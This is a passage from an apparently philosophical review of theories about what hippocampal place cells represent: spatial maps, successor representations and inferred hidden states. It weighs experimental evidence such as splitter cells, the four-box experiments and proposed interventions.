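Robins and colleagues add that using the same cells for space and for something else doesn't extend the map unless the two uses share a representational structure. Distance in ordinary space, for example, is symmetrical, because A is as far from B as B is from A. The successor representation is often asymmetrical. For the runner, M(A, B) is 0.5 but M(B, A) is 0. For the wanderer, these values are 0.67 and 0.33, but only because it visits B twice as often as A. Dividing each value by how often the animal visits the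 predicted place makes the two equal. No such correction works for the runner. So whether a predictive map shares the structure of space can depend on whether the animal's behaviour is reversible.

A spatial map doesn't have to be perfectly regular either. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, argues that the map is a collection of fragments that differ in scale and in how well they preserve distances. If so, the fact that place fields distort distances doesn't by itself show that the map represents something other than space.

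*Spatial representability of neuronal activity* proposes a way to test whether activity is spatial from the pattern of firing alone. Suppose three cells each fire along one unbroken stretch of a track. If every pair fires together somewhere, all three must fire together somewhere, because three stretches that overlap in pairs always share a point. Activity that broke this rule couldn't come from cells that each fire along one stretch. But the test compares structures, and a series of events in time can have the same structure as a track, so the test can't tell them apart. It therefore can't fully answer Howard Eichenbaum's claim, which the paper quotes, that hippocampal representations are "maps of cognition, not maps of physical space".

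A third theory holds that place cells represent hidden states that the brain infers from sequences of experience. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (2021) describes a model of this kind. The model keeps several copies, or clones, of the same observation and learns which clones tend to follow which. It can therefore use earlier observations to distinguish two corridors that look the same but lead to different places. It can also search the learned graph of transitions for new routes, and the paper argues that successor models don't adequately explain such flexible planning.

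Some place cells behave as this theory suggests. *Splitter cells* fire differently on the same stretch of a maze depending on where the animal has come from or where it is going. Neither a simple spatial map nor a successor representation of places can explain this, because both give a cell one value at each location. However, the difference in firing changes gradually over time, which fits a fading record of recent experience better than a switch between hidden states, though the way it depends on the task fits hidden states better.

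The four boxes provide further evidence that place cell firing depends on more than appearance. The boxes had the same shape, but the typical correlation between a cell's firing in different boxes was only 0.10, compared with above 0.5 in earlier experiments with identical compartments. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the rats may have told the boxes apart by the direction in which they entered each one. These differences in direction could help the brain infer separate hidden states, though the rats may also have used smells or cues from the room.

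### From firing to content

Experiments in which the theories predict different results have ruled out some simple answers. The skewed fields on one-way tracks show that place cells don't record distance alone, and the locked-door experiments show that CA1 cells don't always respond to changes in the available routes. Such results can rule out a candidate because, on most theories of representation, a state must carry information about whatever it represents. For example, a cell that fires the same way whether a door is open or locked doesn't represent that the door is locked.

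Inferring what place cells represent from a good correlation is harder, because most of these experiments measured what makes the cells fire, not how the rest of the brain uses their firing. The rats knew which doors were locked, for example, so something in their brains must have carried that information and guided their behaviour, but the CA1 firing that Duvelle and colleagues measured apparently did not. The match between place fields and the arm chosen in the cross-shaped maze is better evidence that the brain uses this firing, but another memory system could have determined both the fields and the choice.

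An intervention could test how later processing uses a place cell's activity. Suppose an animal has learned to run from A to C and now knows there is food at B. While it stands at C, a researcher activates cell B. If the brain uses the cell to calculate expected visits, C should seem more valuable, and the animal might wait there for food. If the brain uses it to find nearby places, the animal should turn back towards B. The result might also depend on the task, because the same cells could help the animal both find a new route and decide whether to stay.

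Shea's theory would then assign a content to each use, according to which match explains the animal's success. Bennett and colleagues' findings suggest another division, in which CA1 records roughly where the animal is and the subiculum uses this record to predict where it will go. This resembles the account in which Othello-GPT first computes the discs on the board and then the legal moves, although Bennett and colleagues think CA1 also makes short-range predictions.

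When an animal wanders freely, "the animal is near B" and "the animal will soon be at B" fit the firing of a CA1 cell with a predictive horizon of about a second almost equally well. Someone who thinks the cell's content is coarse would say that both descriptions may be more precise than what the cell represents. That judgement could change if later processing treated being near B and being about to reach B differently once the animal began to run in only one direction.
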